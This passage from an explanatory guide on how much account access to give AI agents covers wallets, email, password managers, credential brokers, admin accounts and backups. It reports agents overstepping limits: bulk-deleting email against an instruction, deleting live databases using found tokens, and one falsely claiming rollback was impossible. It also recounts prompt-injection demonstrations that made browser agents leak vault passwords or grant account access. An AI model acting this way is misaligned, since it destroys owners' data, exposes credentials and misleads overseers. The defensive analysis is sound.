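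It is unclear how much of this commerce exists. CryptoSlate put the flows through crypto's "agent economy" at $28 trillion in April 2026, but described 76 per cent of them as bots moving stablecoins around. The argument for tiny payments is still sound, but it doesn't require giving an agent access to anyone's savings, since $50 pays for 5,000 requests at a cent each.

### Fifty dollars, two ways

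Suppose a woman has $5,000 in a smart-contract wallet and wants her agent to buy data. She can put $50 in a separate, ordinary wallet and give the agent that wallet's key. Or she can leave the money where it is and give the agent a session key that can spend $50 in total, and only with sellers she has approved. Either way, the agent can spend at most $50 of her money.

| What goes wrong | Separate wallet with $50 | Key capped at $50 on the $5,000 wallet |
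|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a stranger | $50 | Nothing, because the contract refuses |
| The agent overpays a seller on the list | $50 | $50 |
| The agent grants an unlimited allowance | $50, plus any later top-up in that token | $5,000, if the cap counts only transfers |
| An attacker finds a flaw in the wallet's contract | Nothing, because this wallet has no contract | $5,000 |
| The agent finds the main wallet's seed phrase | Everything the phrase controls | Everything the phrase controls |

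The agent can still waste the $50 in the separate wallet. If the owner refills the wallet automatically, it loses its main advantage, because at $50 a week she could lose $2,600 in a year. She also has to create the wallet from a new seed phrase. Many wallet apps will add a second address under the existing phrase, and if she gives the agent that phrase, the agent can spend the $5,000 as well.

The capped key protects better against strangers, and she can cancel it without moving any money. But its protection depends on the contract having no flaws and on the cap covering every way assets can leave, including allowances and messages signed outside the blockchain that let someone collect tokens later. Few owners can check either condition. A company with many regular suppliers and someone to review the contract may find the capped key worthwhile. For a household, the separate wallet is safer,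 provided she tops it up by hand and keeps the main wallet's key and seed phrase off any device the agent can use.

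## Password managers, email and sign-in accounts

Email accounts, password managers and sign-in accounts, like a wallet's seed phrase, matter mainly because of what they give access to. Most services let people who have forgotten a password reset it without logging in. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022), a study of how websites create accounts, describes the usual procedure, in which the service sends a secret code or link to the registered email address or phone number. Anyone who has that code or link can set a new password. A sign-in account, such as a Google or Facebook account, lets its owner log in to other services through a button on their login pages. A password manager stores passwords in an encrypted vault, which the owner unlocks with a main password.

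### Tracing an account's reach

To find out which other accounts an agent could reach from one account, the owner lists her accounts and devices and draws an arrow from each one to every account it can reset, sign in to or unlock. She then starts at the account she wants to give the agent and follows the arrows as far as they go. Researchers call this diagram an account access graph.

If an account requires several items at once, such as a password and a code, *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) scores it as secure as the strongest of them. If any one of several items is enough, the paper scores the account as only as secure as the weakest. On this scoring, adding another way to recover an account can never make it more secure.

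Suppose the woman with the subscriptions wants an agent to sort her email. Her bank, a shop and the cloud account where she keeps documents all have her email address on file.

| Account | To log in | To reset the password | What the mailbox alone opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Password and a code from an app on her phone | Link sent by email | Nothing yet, though the agent can set a new password |
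| Shop | Password | Link sent by email | The whole account, including her saved card |
| Cloud account | Password and a code sent by email | Link sent by email | The whole account |

The bank and the cloud account both use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password. This stops the agent at the bank, because it can't see her phone, but not at the cloud account, where the code arrives in the same mailbox as the reset link.

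The same reasoning can be written in symbols, with *E* for access to her email, *P* for a password and *A* for the phone app. The bank account requires *P* and *A*, and the cloud account requires *P* and *E*. *E* is enough to obtain *P* for either account, so *E* and *A* together open the bank account, and *E* alone opens the cloud account.

She also has to check which other accounts the cloud account can help open. When she set up the phone app, the bank gave her backup codes in case she lost the phone, and she saved them in a document in the cloud account. The agent can now reset her bank password by email and take a code from the document, so access to the mailbox is enough to get into the bank account after all. She wouldn't have found this route by checking the bank's and the mailbox's settings separately.

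Most banks probably require more than access to a customer's email to reset a password. *Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) examined password recovery at 239 busy websites. None of the six financial sites among them reset a password by email alone, and they usually asked for several pieces of information. But an old mailbox may well contain some of that information, such as a card number or a date of birth. The researchers also couldn't test most online banks, because those admit only their own customers.

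In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people and drew graphs of how their accounts were connected. Seven of the graphs had loops. In three cases, two mailboxes could each reset the other, and in two more, a password manager and a cloud account each gave access to the other. An agent with either account in such a loop effectively has both.

For 14 of the 20 participants, the item that gave access to the most was a phone, computer or other device rather than an account. An agent that operates a computer on which its owner is already signed in may therefore have access to more than one that holds her email password. The participants were mostly young people recruited through two universities and a research website, so other households may have simpler graphs.

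### How often email is enough

For *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), Wang, Arora and Reiter created or used accounts on 50 major websites between August and October 2024 and tried every login and reset. With two-factor authentication off, access to the registered email was enough to get into accounts at 44 of 49 sites.

Turning on two-factor authentication helped a lot. Of the 33 sites that offered it, 18 still reset the password by email alone, but email alone opened the account at only six. The phone is also a weak point, because nine of the 33 sites sent both the reset code and the login code by text message. A tally of the combinations that Wang and colleagues list for each site shows that someone with access to both email and text messages could open accounts at 25 of the 33. An agent could have access to both if it runs on a computer that displays text messages from its owner's phone.

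These figures describe well-known sites two years ago, and some have probably changed their procedures since. The researchers also left out checks that block a login from an unfamiliar device or place. These would stop some thieves but are less likely to stop an agent working in the owner's browser, because the login comes from her usual device.

### Reading mail and reading a balance

Read-only access keeps an agent from moving money out of a bank account, but read-only access to a mailbox can still let it into other accounts. An agent that also has a web browser can ask a shop's website to reset the user's password, read the code in the mailbox and log in, all without sending, deleting or changing an email.

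An attacker can also start the reset himself and then needs the agent only to pass on the code, which it could do by email or by opening a web page he controls. Many sites send an alert after a password change, but Wang and colleagues point out that an intruder who controls the mailbox can delete it. Even if nobody deletes the alert, an owner who has handed her inbox to an agent may not read it for days.

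Li and colleagues proposed that email providers detect password-reset messages and require a code from the owner's phone before opening them. They built a prototype on open-source mail servers. With this protection, an agent could read the owner's invoices but not use her reset links, unless it could also read her text messages.

Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, put email first among the things people should be careful about giving an agent, ahead of passwords and payment details. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, he compares inbox access to "the keys to your digital life". His company stands to benefit from such warnings, but the tests of password resets support this one.

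### The agent that cleared an inbox

An agent with permission to change a mailbox can do damage even without resetting any passwords. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, a free program that runs agents on the user's own computer, to tidy her email. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her instruction before acting. It trashed and archived hundreds of messages without asking.

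The same instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software summarises a long session to make room for more text, and that the summary left out her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

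The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes how she told the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer and shut down the processes herself. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it. This seems to conflict with her explanation, although an agent's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence.

She could probably have recovered most of the messages, since archived ones are not lost and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a few weeks. The agent then saved a new rule requiring approval before bulk changes. But this was another written instruction, like the one that had failed, and the agent still had permission to delete. If the mail service had let the agent read and label messages but not remove them, a lost instruction would have mattered much less.

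### Secrets that an agent has read

An account owner can often recover deleted email, but she can't take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. She can only make it useless by changing it separately at every service where she uses it.

If a stolen vault holds 150 logins and each password takes four minutes to change, the owner needs ten hours to change them all, and the thief can use the remaining passwords in the meantime. The owner should start with their email account and end any open sessions there, because otherwise the thief can use it to reset the new passwords. Changing passwords also doesn't protect the other things people keep in vaults. A stolen passport number stays the same, and if a crypto wallet's seed phrase is stolen, the owner has to move the coins to a new wallet.

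An agent can spread a secret even if it never contacts a stranger. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when somebody pastes a key into a chat, the software may copy it into the conversation history, logs, error messages, the agent's memory and code the agent writes. Deleting the chat may leave several of those copies in place, and anyone who finds one can use the key if it has no expiry date.

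*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests by Okta, which sells identity software, of how readily OpenClaw discloses credentials when run on several models. In one test, an agent was asked to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The form asked for an email address. Without any planted instruction, the agent entered every credential it had, including passwords and a GitHub access token.

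That agent ran on a small model designed to work without the usual safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to how the leading models behave. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and refused them. But one on Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed a login token to a tester playing an attacker who controlled the owner's chat account. Another agent handed over a token for a Gmail account, then warned that it should be revoked. Kirk and Daly report individual cases without success rates, so their tests show that such leaks can happen but not how often.

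### An agent's browser and an open vault

A password manager protects its vault well against someone who doesn't have the password, but much less against an agent in a browser where the owner has already unlocked it. *PerplexedBrowser*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs, demonstrates this with the password manager 1Password and Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent.

The researchers put instructions in a calendar invitation and asked Comet to deal with the meeting. The agent went to the vault, displayed a stored password and sent it to an address the researchers controlled. In a second demonstration, it changed the password of the 1Password account itself and sent out the details needed to log in elsewhere. In both cases the user saw an ordinary message about the meeting.

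In the set-up the researchers tested, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the vault's website. Their attack didn't exploit a conventional software flaw. Two-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from logging in to the stolen account, but wouldn't have stopped the agent from reading entries in the open vault.

Zenity reported its findings to Perplexity and 1Password in November 2025. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let business customers block the agent from chosen sites. 1Password added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and ask the owner before filling in a password, using a pop-up the agent can't see. As The Decoder noted, some of the fixes are optional, so a user who keeps the default settings doesn't get them.

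Zenity gives no success rate, and the newest models resist planted instructions far better than those of 2025. An owner who accepts the remaining risk for a shop account might still refuse it for a password vault, because one successful attack could expose everything in it.

### A breach that began with an AI tool

Attackers who breach an agent's maker can also gain the access its customers have given it. In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites, disclosed a breach that had begun at Context.ai, which offered an AI office tool. Vercel was not a customer, but according to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions (The Hacker News, 2026).

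According to a timeline by the security company Trend Micro, the attack began in about February, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole company credentials. In March the attacker got into Context.ai's systems and took the tokens that users had granted the company for access to their accounts. The attacker used one to enter the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, which covers email and documents, and from there moved into Vercel's internal systems.

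In a bulletin quoted by Paganini (2026) in *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed*, Vercel described the exposed settings as non-sensitive and the customer data as limited. It later said the attack on Context.ai's app might have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

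A broad delegated token for a work account exposes the company to break-ins at the tool's maker. In this case the employee hadn't given away a password and no agent had misbehaved, so a more robust model would not have helped. A token for a single folder would have been much less useful to the attacker. The risk is even greater for people who administer a company's cloud systems or sign-in service.

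An agent can also grant this kind of access itself. IT Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* describes a demonstration by the security company SquareX in which researchers asked Comet's agent to gather material for a project. A file-sharing app requested access to the user's Google account and email, and the agent granted it because it treated the request as part of the task. The owner never approved this access herself, and closing the browser doesn't remove it. She has to revoke it in her Google settings.

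### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is software that logs in or signs a request on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never sees the password or key. The version that Kenney and colleagues describe, for programs that call a service directly, works as follows:

1. The owner stores a key with the broker and specifies which service it is for.
2. The agent receives a list of the connections it can use, such as GitHub, but no keys.
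3. The agent writes a request and names a connection.
4. The broker adds the key only if the request is going to the service the owner specified. It does this outside the part of the system that the agent can inspect.
5. The service checks the key and replies, and the agent receives the reply.

Kenney and colleagues tested this design with 16 checks in September 2026, and all 16 gave the secure result. The agent's code made a logged-in request to GitHub without holding the key. The researchers didn't find the key when they looked where programs usually store keys. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back what they receive, and the key didn't appear in the replies.

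The authors work for Corvic AI and tested Corvic's own vault in their own account. They call the study small and say it is not a certification. They didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request elsewhere, or how the broker works with a browser. One connection failed because someone had configured it to send the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't complete its task.

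They also scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding the broker. These scores are their own judgement, not measurements, but the differences between them are useful:

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent sends a key to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Planted instructions misdirect the agent | 25 | 12 |
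| The connection allows more than the task needs | 20 | 15 |

The last score barely falls because hiding a credential from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account. If the woman's agent logs in to the shop through a broker, it can't tell anyone her password, but it can still order a $900 sofa or change the delivery address, and the shop will treat both as her own acts.

Brokers for websites have the same limit. Browserbase, which makes browsers for agents, has worked with 1Password on a system in which the agent asks to log in to a site, a person approves and the password stays hidden. The approval covers the login but not each action the agent takes afterwards. Bhargava worries mainly that agents get passwords from vaults and then operate with unrestricted access. He would prefer websites to recognise agents and give them narrower permissions. Until they do, using a broker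 is still better than sharing a password in a chat.

The browser also stores the session in a small file called a cookie, and an agent that can read that file may be able to copy the session. In one of Okta's tests, an agent accepted a suggestion to transfer cookies from one browser to another, but technical problems stopped it. A good broker for websites therefore has to protect the session as well as the password.

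For a mailbox, a broker does very little. It hides the email password but lets the agent read every reset code that arrives.

### A separate mailbox for the agent

Most people who want an agent's help with email want it to find invoices, sort newsletters or draft replies, and little of that requires access to their main mailbox. They can create a second address for the agent and automatically forward only certain messages to it, such as invoices from suppliers they have listed. The agent may still misread an invoice or follow an instruction planted in one. But if no account uses the new address for password resets, the agent can't use it to get into other accounts.

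This is less convenient. The agent will miss an invoice from a supplier who isn't on the list, and its replies will come from an unfamiliar address unless she sends them herself. The forwarding rule also has to be narrow, because a rule that forwards everything from the shop would include its reset links.

Owners who decide that the agent needs the main mailbox anyway can still limit which accounts it can open by registering their bank, cloud account and password manager under a different address that the agent can't read. They should also turn on a second factor that doesn't arrive by email, and keep the backup codes on paper. In the worked example, the agent could then open the shop account but not the bank or cloud account.

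The case for withholding a password manager is simpler because an agent rarely needs more than a few of its logins. The owner can put those few in a broker, or in a separate vault that contains nothing else, and run the agent in a browser profile without her own password manager or signed-in accounts. If she has moved her important accounts to a second email address, she should also check which recovery address it uses. Many people list their old mailbox, which would let an agent with access to it reset the new mailbox's password.

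## Administrative accounts

An agent that can read a mailbox may get into many other accounts, but in each it can do only what the service allows the account's owner. An agent with an administrative account can also change those limits and other users' access, and can delete or reconfigure systems that others depend on. Most administrative accounts belong to companies, but anyone with their own website or email domain has at least one.

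Unlike other accounts, an administrative account lets its holder change the rules that limit the holder. An agent can't raise the limit on a $200 prepaid card, but if a company caps its spending on cloud computers at $200 a day and also gives it an administrative login, the agent can raise the cap. Zhou and Zhang's condition for a plan that needs no new access, *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, gives no protection here, because an agent that can add permissions to *G* can make the condition hold for any plan. A company therefore has to judge an administrative account by everything the agent could use it to grant itself, not by its current settings.

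An agent with an administrative account can get round its own permissions without editing them, by creating a second user with wider rights or resetting someone else's password. It can also delete the record of what it did. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to files across the company's devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

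### The hardest act to undo in each account

| Account | What it controls | How the holder can loosen its own limits | Act that is hardest to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud root account | Everything a company rents from a cloud provider | Removes access rules, spending caps and logging | Destroying the encryption keys, which makes the data unreadable, along with any backups that use the same keys |
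| Database owner | The records in a database | Grants further rights in the database | Deleting the database together with its backups |
| Identity administrator | Who can log in to the company's systems | Makes itself or a new user an administrator of other systems | Removing every other administrator and their ways of recovering access |
| Domain registrar | Where the company's web and email addresses lead | Turns off the lock that prevents transfers | Transferring the domain to a stranger |
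| Code repository with deployment rights | The code that runs the live service | Edits scripts that run with more authority than it has | Releasing code that corrupts live records or sends them to outsiders |
| Backup system | Copies of everything else | Shortens the time for which it keeps copies | Deleting the last good copy |

A registrar is a company that registers domain names. Anyone who can log in to a domain's registrar account can redirect the domain's email, including password-reset links, so the login gives at least as much access as all the domain's mailboxes combined. People who use their own domain for email should protect the registrar login as carefully as the mailbox.

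Permission to change a company's code can give an agent more power than it appears to. Many companies have a program that installs new code on the live service as soon as somebody adds it to the main version. An agent that can change the main version may then be able to do anything that program can. If the program can delete the database, the agent can delete it too by adding a line to a script.

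### Whether a deleted database comes back

A company can make changes to its own database reversible for a set period, which a customer can't do for a wire transfer already sent to the wrong roofer. The company has to set this up before anything goes wrong.

Suppose an online shop takes ten orders an hour, day and night, and has two years of orders in a database. At 4 p.m. an agent with the database owner's login deletes the database. The shop loses every order placed since the last surviving backup. It is also offline for an hour if its staff take 10 minutes to notice, 30 to load the backup and 20 to check it.

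| Newest surviving copy | Orders lost | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Made within the last hour, in a separate account | Up to 10 | 1 hour |
| Made at 2 a.m., in a separate account | 140, or 14 hours' worth | 1 hour |
| Made 90 days ago, in a separate account | About 21,600 | 1 hour for the old records, and perhaps weeks to reconstruct the rest |
| None, because the backups were in the account the agent used | About 175,000 | Never, unless the provider has a copy of its own |

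The agent did the same thing in every row. To be sure of one of the better results, the shop needs to keep backups in a second account, with a login the agent can't use. The backup program should be able to add copies to that account but not delete or overwrite them. If the copies are encrypted, the key should be kept there too.

A live duplicate of the database usually repeats a deletion within seconds, so it can't replace a backup. A shop also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice damage. If an agent corrupts some prices and nobody notices for 40 days, a shop that keeps backups for 30 days has only corrupted ones left.

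Two recent accidents with files show how much it matters where the copy is kept. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes one in which a developer told a coding agent to test repairs on copies and leave his working files alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point somewhere else. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored versions that Git, a program that records file history, would have used to restore them. Git could still list thousands of filenames but couldn't recover the contents.

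In the other incident, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers, and it deleted a year of his lecture notes. He got them back through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Owners also have to test their backups. The makers of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition, had to edit a season again from raw footage after it was deleted and their backup system failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites newspaper sources who said an AI agent had deleted the finished season, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". A working backup would have saved the season in either case.

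### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming service. Replit used one database for both the preview and the live app, so the agent had access to the live records from the start without a special login. By SaaStr's count, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

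Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the instruction many times, eleven of them in capital letters. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him as saying that the rollback worked after all. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

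Replit's chief executive promised to separate test and live databases automatically, improve rollbacks and add a planning-only mode for the agent. In October, Replit (2025) began keeping deleted databases for seven days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the live database indirectly by restructuring the test database, because Replit applies the new structure to the live one when the owner publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but an owner who approves them without reading them could still lose a column of customer records.

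The second deletion happened in February 2026 to DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The developer who writes as alexeyondata describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He used Claude Code to manage his Amazon cloud systems through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of the ones it manages. The agent ran commands from his computer, apparently with his own access to Amazon.

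He had just changed computers and left Terraform's list on the old one, so Terraform began building duplicates of systems that already existed. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it was working, he copied the old list across, and the agent started using it without his noticing. The agent then proposed a single Terraform command to remove everything on the list. He thought this was logical and let it run. The command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of homework and other submissions.

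No written rule forbade the command that deleted the database. The agent had earlier advised its user to keep his new project separate from the course platform, which would have prevented the accident, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. The deletion also removed the automated backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

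He reports no change by Amazon, but he now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a program loads the latest one into a new database and checks that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, a setting that makes Amazon refuse to delete the database. But he notes that anyone with the right access can turn it off from the same command line, so it would stop an accident more reliably than an agent trying to get around it.

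In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a credential didn't match, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the rented disk that holds a database.

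The agent searched for a credential that would let it delete data and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses at Railway, the company's cloud provider, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. The agent assumed that the deletion, which took nine seconds, would affect only the test environment.

Cursor's instructions, as the agent later quoted them, forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but didn't mention storage volumes. Crane thinks the rule plainly covered the deletion. Its purpose surely did, but an agent can miss a case the wording omits. Lemkin's instructions also failed, although they had no such gap.

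Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so they appeared to be lost too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. But nobody should count on a provider's private copy. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted eleven days before Crane's was. An employee replied that a deletion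 made by a program was immediate and permanent.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) then announced that the company would hold such deletions for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its website. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so the change would have left time to reverse it. A company that closes for the weekend might not notice in time, since the window for a deletion on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon.

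Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's sign-up steps didn't make it obvious which to choose. As he describes them, the ordinary tokens differ in where they work, from a whole account down to one environment of a project, but he doesn't say they differ in what they can do there. So a narrower token for managing the live site's addresses might still have been able to delete its database.

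### Minimum rules

These cases support three rules for any agent that does administrative work:

- It has no right to change its own permissions, the logs or the backups, or to control anything else that can.
- It uses separate credentials for testing and for live systems.
- It gets extra rights only temporarily, for a named task.

To follow the first rule, a company should send logs to an account that the agent can add to but not edit. The agent should be able to propose changes to deployment scripts, but someone else should apply them. A company can't follow this rule if it gives the agent an ordinary cloud root, identity administrator or registrar account, so it should withhold all three.

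The second rule would have prevented an accident with a much newer model than Crane's. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his live database. The agent used a program that compares database designs. The program needs a scratch database, which it empties before it starts, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. The program wiped all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data. If the agent had held only a test credential, it could not have connected the program to the live database.

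Separate credentials must also be stored in separate places. Crane's agent was working in the test environment, but it could search files that contained a token for the live one. Before an agent starts work on a computer, the owner should move or revoke any live credential stored there.

Temporary elevation, the third rule, gives an agent greater rights for a short time. It could work like this:

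1. The agent normally has a credential that can read settings and error reports but change nothing.
2. When it needs more, it requests a specific change, such as adding a column for gift messages to the shop's order table.
3. A system that the agent can't alter checks the request and, for a risky change, gets a person's approval.
4. That system issues a credential that covers only the change and expires after 30 minutes.
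5. A log outside the agent's control records the request, the approval and everything the agent did.

If the agent needs administrative access twice a week, a powerful credential exists for one hour in 168, or 0.6 per cent of the time. For the rest of the week, the agent cannot find a working one, whether it is following a planted instruction or searching through files on its own. If the token had expired after PocketOS last changed its web addresses, Crane's agent could not have used it.

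A 30-minute limit does little to prevent damage before the credential expires, though. Thirty minutes is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took, so the credential has to be narrow in scope as well as brief. It also mustn't let the agent create anything that outlasts it, since an agent with ten minutes as identity administrator could create a permanent user with full rights.

Some suppliers already offer part of this. Railway has a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the customer's disk, and covers only the projects the customer picks. Abdelwahab also says that Railway's built-in agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway forum user johanstivenrengifo reports that he asked this agent to analyse a connection error and it deleted his database's disk. Nobody has confirmed his account, but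 it is a reason to test a supplier's safeguards on a disposable database.

### Human administrators delete things too

Operations work, which means keeping a company's systems running, is one of the most useful things an agent can do. If a service fails at 3 a.m., when the only person who understands it is asleep, an agent can read thousands of lines of error reports before she can get to her computer. Defenders of giving agents administrative access can also point out that human administrators sometimes delete the wrong database.

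The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour outage. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for checking cloud bills, in parts of mainland China. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with a person typing commands. The Stack quotes the company as saying that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

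Amazon blamed the December incident on user error rather than AI error, which is compatible with its critics' explanation. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the permissions were at fault, the remedy is to tighten them, whether a person or an AI tool is using them.

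The evidence on whether agents or people make more of these mistakes is thin. After reports that AI-written code had caused outages in its online shop, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI wasn't the cause. The count is Amazon's own and doesn't include how much of the work agents did. Suppose agents were involved in one incident in ten. They would have about twice as many incidents per change as people if they made 5 per cent of all changes, but only a ninth as many if they made half.

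Railway argues that agents differ from people because a person hesitates before a dangerous command, while an agent goes on to the next step. Abdelwahab adds that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in this view, since its service carried out the PocketOS deletion without asking for confirmation. The other cases are mixed. Lemkin's agent misled him about recovery, but the agents that wiped the 22 tables and the 48,218 files both stopped and reported the damage to their owners.

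Even if agents were as careful as people, their speed would leave less time for anyone to step in. That matters most for destructive commands, which much operations work doesn't require. An agent can find the cause of a failure, write the repair and test it on a copy, and then a person can run it. The developer behind DataTalks.Club now has the agent prepare the plan, then reads it and runs the commands himself.

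This suits him because he can read a Terraform plan. Many of Railway's newer customers rely on agents because they aren't engineers, and they may approve a plan they can't follow. They depend much more on the provider's defaults, such as holding deletions and keeping agents out of live databases. They can still give an agent full administrative rights over a replaceable test system with invented customers, no live credentials and a spending cap set from another account.

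## Granting part of an account instead of all of it

An engineer can have an agent prepare a database change and then run the change himself, but few people would make every water bill payment this way. Under the principle of least privilege, an account's owner can give an agent only the access it needs, instead of withholding the account or sharing its password. For example, the owner can authorise the agent to pay certain companies, up to a certain amount, until a certain date.

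Even professionals rarely grant access this narrowly. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite a supplier's analysis in which people and programs used 1 per cent of the permissions they held across cloud services. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, nine of the 35 participants controlled both which data their agents could access and which tools they could call.

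### An agent that pays the household's bills

Suppose the woman with the subscriptions wants an agent to pay her electricity, water, broadband, phone and insurance bills, which usually total about $410 a month, and her payment provider lets her set any limits she likes. The table applies to this case the five levels at which Surapani and colleagues define least privilege.

| Level | Limit on the bill payer |
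|---|---|
| Which tools it sees | List invoices, list past payments, pay a bill |
| Whether this step needs the tool | The payment tool works only when there is an unpaid invoice |
| Which arguments it may use | Five payees, her own customer number with each, one payment per payee a month, and caps of $200 for electricity, $80 for water, $75 for broadband, $50 for the phone and $95 for insurance |
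| How much data comes back | The amount, due date and customer number from each invoice |
| What a sub-agent inherits | The helper that reads invoices cannot pay |

The caps add up to $500 a month. The agent has its own identity with the provider and a token that expires at the end of each month. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and a limited role may be able to read or change more than its owner intended.

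The first level takes some work because tools often come in bundles. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent connects to GitHub, where programmers store code, with an older type of token. It gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. The bill-paying agent likewise doesn't need a tool that adds payees or raises limits.

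Agents don't reliably pick the less privileged tool when they have a choice. In a benchmark of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that audits an agent's tools in advance and then shows the agent only the tools it needs for its current step.

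A provider that limits an agent to a list of payees must also fix the customer number for each one, because that number determines whose bill a payment settles. Otherwise, an attacker could send a fake electricity invoice with his own customer number and have the agent pay his bill. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit, all commonly used to build agents. They let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether each call, with its particular recipient and amount, is authorised.

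The helper reads the invoices because they contain text from outsiders. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar design for coding agents. The software sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads anything from the code repository, so an instruction planted in a file can't raise it. Any helper gets its permissions from within that limit.

Where each limit is enforced also matters. Surapani and colleagues point out that a check close to the model can take account of the task but is easier to bypass than a check at the service, which has little information about the task. The provider should therefore enforce the caps and the limits on payees and customer numbers, which don't depend on the task. The agent's own software can decide whether the current step calls for a payment.

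*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping access minimal for as long as it lasts. The bill payer may need access for only a few minutes a month, and its token could stay valid for weeks after the last payment even if every payment was legitimate. The provider could prevent this by revoking the token after the fifth payment.

### What the bill payer can still get wrong

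The agent can't pay a stranger under these limits, but it can still:

- pay $190 for electricity when the company has misread the meter and the correct bill is $140
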